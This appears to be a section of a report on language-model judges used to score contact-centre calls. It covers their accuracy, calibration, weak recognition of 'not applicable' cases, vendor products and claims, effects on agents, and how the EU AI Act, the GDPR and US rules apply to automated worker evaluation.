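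With a decision model, a centre doesn't need a trained router like STREAQ's, because it can refer every answer whose probability falls below a threshold. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, with Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 as the second. On 1,610 pairs of AI-written responses, Jev referred 31% of the decisions to GPT-6, and the combination picked the better response slightly more often than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of harder problems, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but Jev had to refer 74% of the pairs.

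Jev's computed probabilities had no clear advantage over the ones GPT-6 wrote. On the hardest pairs, GPT-6's probabilities distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better than Jev's did, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.75. On the other pairs, the two did about equally well. However, GPT-6 gave a probability of 0.9 or more to a larger share of its errors than Jev did, so a fixed threshold would accept more of them.

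Li and colleagues found that Jev did about as well as GPT-6 when the answer could be read off the text, but worse when the judge had to work something out, as in maths or logic. Whether an agent asked for a security word can be read off the text, so a larger model may add little on such questions. On Dialpad's QA task, the best generative model beat Jev by only 1.5 points.

Referral may not help much with soft-skill questions either, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three generative judges on seven sets of texts that people had rated for qualities such as coherence. On Jev's 12 highest-confidence errors in each set, the generative judges repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, against about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. Even with the best possible threshold, referral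 to these judges never gained more than 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of Jev's 72 high-confidence errors were on items that the raters disagreed about. But if the company trusts its reviewers' standard, a second model is a poor check on the first. Referral would not expose the high-confidence errors either, because it covers only answers below the threshold. To find them, reviewers need to score a random sample that includes answers above the threshold.

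### Reluctance to choose "none"

Most decision models seldom chose "none" in the Dialpad study. In one task, they matched a customer's request to a list of intents that included "no intent" as an option. Jev was right on 92% of the requests that had a match but recognised only 22% of those that didn't. Eight of the nine decision models recognised between 6% and 27% of the requests without a match. The ninth, Gemini-Decision-1, recognised 87%, slightly more than the best generative models. Jev sometimes missed these requests even when it gave its answer a high probability. Of its 14 wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.9, 12 assigned an intent to a request that had none.

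This could matter for scorecards, where "not applicable" is often the correct answer. The French supervisors studied by Danieli and colleagues marked 110 of 288 calls N/A on whether the agent gave reasons for asking the customer to wait. A judge that recognised only 22% of such cases would give about 86 of those calls a pass or fail instead of N/A. If it chose "no", agents would lose points on calls where they never asked the customer to wait.

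Laskar and colleagues offered only "yes" and "no" on the two scorecard tasks, so they did not test this directly. The customer requests were also synthetic. Other results for Jev are mixed. Madrid-García found that it chose "I don't know" on only 10.5% of the medical questions where that was correct, but GPT-6 Sol did no better, at 8.6%. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev recognised 78% of the out-of-scope requests in a public set of customer requests with an "out of scope" option.

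A centre could avoid relying on the N/A option by first asking whether the situation arose. If the answer to "Did the agent ask the customer to wait?" is "no", the software can skip the question about reasons. The first answer can be wrong too, but it concerns something visible in the transcript.

Questions that the transcript can't answer are harder for judges. Li and colleagues had Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 judge whether AI-written responses contained false information, without giving them a source to check against. The judges were right 54% to 56% of the time, close to guessing, yet the average probability they gave their answers was between 0.91 and 0.96. A judge may have the same problem with a scorecard question like "Did the agent give correct information?" unless it also receives the company's policies.

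### What 87% accuracy means for a whole scorecard

Companies use judges to produce total scores, so errors on separate questions add up. On a scorecard with 20 questions, a judge with 87% accuracy makes an average of 20 × 0.13 = 2.6 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is

$$0.87^{20} \approx 6\%$$

| Accuracy per question | Expected errors in 20 answers | Scorecards with no errors |
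|---|---|---|
| 87% | 2.6 | 6% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

As with sub-criteria, if errors clustered in the same calls, more scorecards would be free of errors, but the faulty ones would each contain more.

The judge's errors only partly cancel out in the total. An agent who deserves "yes" on 16 of 20 questions, each worth five points, should score 80. If the judge is 87% accurate on both "yes" and "no" answers, it wrongly fails an average of 2.1 of the 16 and wrongly passes 0.5 of the other four, so the average score is about 72. With a pass mark of 75, the agent would fail about half of such calls. The same errors would raise the score of an agent who deserved very few points.

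If the probabilities were calibrated, the software could multiply each question's points by the probability of "yes", awarding 4.5 points for a five-point question at 90%. The centre's average score over many calls would then be accurate, but this would not make any single agent's score reliable.

Referral helps individual agents more, but reviewers would have to open nearly every call. If 80% of answers reach a probability of 0.9, an average 20-answer scorecard has four that don't, and only about 1% of scorecards have none, again assuming independence. Even if reviewers corrected all four, the other 16, at 94% accuracy, would all be right on only 37% of scorecards.

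## Scoring products in use and the rules that apply to them

Many contact centres buy their judge model as part of a commercial product. The centre still writes or chooses the questions and usually supplies scored examples, so the quality of the scores depends on the centre's work as well as the vendor's model.

### Setting up Google's Quality AI

Quality AI is Google Cloud's tool for scoring transcripts of calls and chats. Google's *Get started with Quality AI* describes four stages. The customer writes a scorecard, uploads conversations that people have already scored, waits four to eight hours while the software adapts the model to those conversations, and launches the new version. Google calls the adaptation "calibration", but it doesn't involve probabilities.

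For each question, the company using the product enters the permitted answers, the points for each, and instructions on when each answer applies. Google Cloud's *Quality AI best practices* gives the example "Did the agent address the customer's primary concern before cross-selling?" The answer is "yes" if the agent resolved the issue and then tried to sell something, "no" if the sales attempt came first, and N/A if the agent didn't try to sell anything. These instructions serve as sub-criteria, and a reader can check each one against a transcript.

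Google's other examples are weaker. One question is whether the agent understood the customer's needs by asking thoughtful questions, and the instructions count it as a "no" if the agent "only asked necessary questions", such as a zip code. An agent who needed only a zip code to solve the problem could fail. The instructions for a question about greetings call for a warm opening that suits the customer's cultural background, but they don't define what separates a "yes" from a "no", although Google tells its own customers to do so.

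Google recommends at least 100 example conversations per question and 40 per answer. Without any examples, the company gets a general model that hasn't been given its expected answers. For a question on empathy, Google suggests a mix of 75% "yes" and 25% "no". At that mix, 100 conversations would contain only 25 "no" answers, so the company would need 160 conversations to reach 40. If agents fail a question in only 2% of calls, reviewers would have to score about 2,000 random calls to find 40 failures.

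The examples also have to be consistent. Google advises customers to have several people score the same conversation and to look for a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.2. This is a very low bar. If two reviewers each answer "yes" 75% of the time, chance agreement is 0.625, and a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to an observed agreement of

$$0.625 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.625) = 70\%$$

Each reviewer would fail 25 of 100 calls, but they would agree on only 10 of those failures. The French supervisors' kappa of 0.25 on "ability to listen" would pass this test, but a model trained on their answers would learn little.

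The software calculates a conversation's score by dividing the points earned by the maximum possible, leaving out any question answered N/A. In an example from Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics*, seven "yes" answers, two "no" answers and one N/A give a score of 7/9, or 78%. If the judge answered "no" instead of N/A, the score would drop to 7/10, or 70%. Judges that choose "none" too rarely, as most decision models did in Dialpad's test, could make many errors of this kind.

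### Comparing the product's answers with people's

A reviewer can change any answer in Quality AI. The software then recalculates the score, marks the answer as manually updated, and adds it to the example conversations. The number of corrections is a poor measure of accuracy, and the corrections could skew the model. If most come from agents who dispute a "no", the new examples will mostly teach the model to answer "yes".

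Google's setup guide has no step between calibration and launch in which the customer tests the model on conversations it hasn't learned from. Customers can add one by holding back some of the scored calls from calibration and comparing the model's answers with the reviewers' on each question.

Calabrio's customers mostly choose from a ready-made list of questions, nearly all with the answers yes, no and N/A, and need a higher-priced licence to write their own. A vendor can test a fixed list once for all its customers, but the list may not match what a company means by good service. Some of Calabrio's questions also overlap. Under active listening, one is whether the agent kept the conversation on track and another is whether the agent guided it and kept it focused, so a centre that picks both counts nearly the same behaviour twice.

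Neither approach recovers information missing from the transcript. Google tells customers to exclude questions about tone of voice, and Genesys' *AI scoring best practices* states that the company's scoring ignores tone, timestamps and call duration.

### The pilot at Iterable

Iterable, a marketing software company, tried an automated QA tool on its support tickets in 2025 and ended the pilot after four weeks. Mitchell (2025), in *Why Are So Many Contact Center Auto-QA Projects Failing?*, quotes Neil Smith, the company's vice president of technical support, as saying that the AI "gave inaccurate or irrelevant insights". Managers still had to check tickets by hand, and agents didn't find the feedback useful.

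That is a fair reason to stop, since a tool saves managers little time if they have to recheck its output. But the account omits the product's name, how many tickets it scored, how often it was wrong, and whether Iterable gave it scored examples. The fault could lie with the model, the scorecard or the setup.

Mitchell's article blames the buyer's strategy more often than the technology. Justin Robbins, an analyst, says that centres first need a process to find and remove the causes of bad service. Emmanuel Doubinsky, of the QA software company Scorebuddy, blames vendors whose products began as customer-sentiment tools, because those products score too coarsely to evaluate individual agents. Both explanations are plausible, but Scorebuddy competes with those vendors, and neither man was describing Iterable. Smith's first complaint was about accuracy, which better coaching wouldn't fix.

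The article also quotes Chris Crosby, a consultant who says he talks every week to a company that is "unimpressed" with its automated QA. Disappointed companies are probably more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a consultant, so this isn't evidence that most projects fail.

A four-week pilot is long enough to produce much better evidence. If managers scored 100 tickets without seeing the tool's answers, they could estimate its accuracy on one question to within about eight percentage points. They could then decide whether each disagreement came from a mistake by the tool, a mistake by the reviewer or the wording of the question.

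### Success stories and accuracy claims

The published successes are no better documented. The title of Level AI's *Feelings to facts* credits the vendor's software with a 12% rise in "iCSAT" and 60% more efficiency at the software company Smartsheet. The "i" stands for "inferred", because Level AI's software estimates customers' satisfaction from their conversations. The same product therefore guided the changes and measured the result. Smartsheet also gave its product managers dashboards showing which topics made customers unhappy. If the managers fixed those problems, satisfaction could have risen without any change in how agents handled calls.

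The best-known accuracy claim comes from *AI mastery in customer care*, by the consultancy McKinsey. It estimates that a largely automated process could be more than 90% accurate, compared with 70% to 80% for manual scoring, and could cut QA costs by more than half. McKinsey bases the estimate on "our early work in this space" but doesn't define accuracy or publish a method. It also advises companies on such projects.

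The comparison requires a standard better than ordinary manual scoring. Suppose that reviewers are right 75% of the time on yes/no questions, a model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.25 = 70\%$$

If those reviewers' labels were the benchmark, the 90% model would look 70% accurate and a perfect one would look 75% accurate. McKinsey must therefore have used better labels, perhaps from a panel of experts, or measured the two figures in different ways. If the experts also helped refine the model's prompts, the model had a chance to learn their standard, and the ordinary reviewers may not have had that chance.

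If failures are rare, a model may also reach 90% accuracy by passing every conversation. McKinsey reports that a financial services company achieved more than 90% accuracy "across key quality parameters", but doesn't say which parameters or how often agents failed them. The company also found measures that are forecast to cut its contact-centre costs by 25% to 30%.

Kaizo's *How Accurate Is AI QA?*, from another vendor, defines accuracy more usefully as how closely the automated score agrees with that of a human reviewer who applies the same criteria and scores in line with colleagues. Accuracy is then relative to a company's own standard, so one customer's figure is of little use to another. A buyer should ask who gave the reference answers, whether the reviewers saw the model's answers first, how well they agreed with one another, and what share of the actual failures the model found, because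 an overall percentage doesn't include this information.

### Effects on agents

Little field evidence exists on how automated scoring affects agents, and most of it concerns AI tools in general. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) is based on interviews with 13 agents at a power company's call centre. An AI assistant saved them some typing and memorising but added compliance work and psychological strain. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports on a South Korean study in which AI worsened call-centre workers' conditions and increased their emotional labour. Neither study separates the effect of scoring from that of other AI tools.

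Vendors and the trade press provide more direct but weaker evidence. According to Kaizo's *Why Some Agents Actually Prefer Being Scored by AI*, agents complain about software that only checks whether they used a particular phrase. A minority prefer AI to human reviewers because it is consistent and free of personal grudges, they can read its criteria in advance, and a supervisor can overturn its scores. Kaizo sells scoring software, but the complaints it reports are unflattering enough to be credible. CX Today's *The Algorithm Never Blinks* also warns that hidden metrics erode trust.

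A judge model has no personal animosity toward the workers it scores, but names and past coaching notes can change its answers. It also scores every call, which may feel quite different to workers from two reviews a week. Doellgast and O'Brady argue from their survey that call centres can reduce stress and burnout by using monitoring to develop workers rather than discipline them. If so, how a company uses its scores may matter as much as whether a person or a model produces them. A survey can't establish that using monitoring this way reduces stress and burnout, because employers who do so may also treat staff better in other ways.

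No published study seems to compare agents' trust, stress or number of disputes before and after a centre introduced automated scoring. A large centre could measure the effects by introducing it in some teams a few months before the others.

### The EU's AI Act

Scoring software is one example of the wider use of automated tools to manage workers. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. The EU's AI Act treats many such tools as high-risk, including AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour (Annex III).

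This category clearly seems to cover a judge model that scores named agents for their employer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that performance includes quality of work and that the category applies even if the scores don't affect pay. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that having a person make the final decision doesn't change the classification either.

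The act exempts some systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026). EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. Using the judge only to choose which calls reviewers hear would therefore probably not avoid the high-risk rules.

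Sending the results only to the agent might keep a scoring product out of the high-risk category. The draft guidelines exclude tools that support workers and flag possible problems to them alone. The European Commission's *Employment* examples also exclude a system that assesses voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee. On the same basis, a centre could offer agents private feedback on every call, as long as supervisors never saw it. However, the guidelines are still a draft, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

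The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in Annex III. Private companies' systems on the market or in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether replacing the judge with a newer model would count as a significant change.

From that date, employers that use a covered system must tell workers and their representatives before introducing it, and must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. Vendors must state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used. That should make claims like "over 90%" easier to check. But the technical standards that would help companies comply are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October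 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared.

Since February 2025, the rules have prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A language model that judges only the transcript doesn't use such data, but using one to decide from the recording whether an agent sounded bored or irritated could well be illegal.

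### Data protection and American rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

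Article 22 probably doesn't cover a score that a supervisor uses as one topic in a coaching session, but it probably does cover a program that withholds a bonus whenever the average score is below 75, if the bonus is large enough to matter. Requiring a supervisor's signature may not take the program outside Article 22. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a QA score that supervisors almost always accept.

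In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A rationale written by a language model judge might not be enough, since it can be persuasive without giving the real cause of the model's answer.

In the United States, Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination in pay, promotion and other terms of employment, whether the employer relies on a human reviewer or a model. State rules vary. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal, and prohibits uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect in those decisions.

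California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025 and gave businesses until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about pay (including bonuses), promotion and dismissal when technology replaces human judgement. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

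### What a real appeal requires

A supervisor who approves scores without opening the calls would fail California's test. The Commission is similarly sceptical of nominal oversight, and its examples of high-risk systems include a ride-hailing platform that formally has human oversight but where "appeals rarely alter outcomes".

To review a disputed QA score properly, someone should listen to the recording and answer the scorecard question before reading the judge's rationale. The centre also needs to keep a record of the scorecard's wording and the model version that produced the score. Google's customers can edit their questions and launch a new version within a day, which might give a different answer for last month's call.

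A company that takes appeals seriously may need nearly as many reviewers as it did before automated scoring. At the average of 33 calls per agent a day in Doellgast and O'Brady's survey, a centre with 100 agents handles about 66,000 calls in a month of 20 working days. If agents dispute the score of one call in a hundred, reviewers have 660 disputes to settle. Two manual reviews per agent a week would come to about 800 a month.
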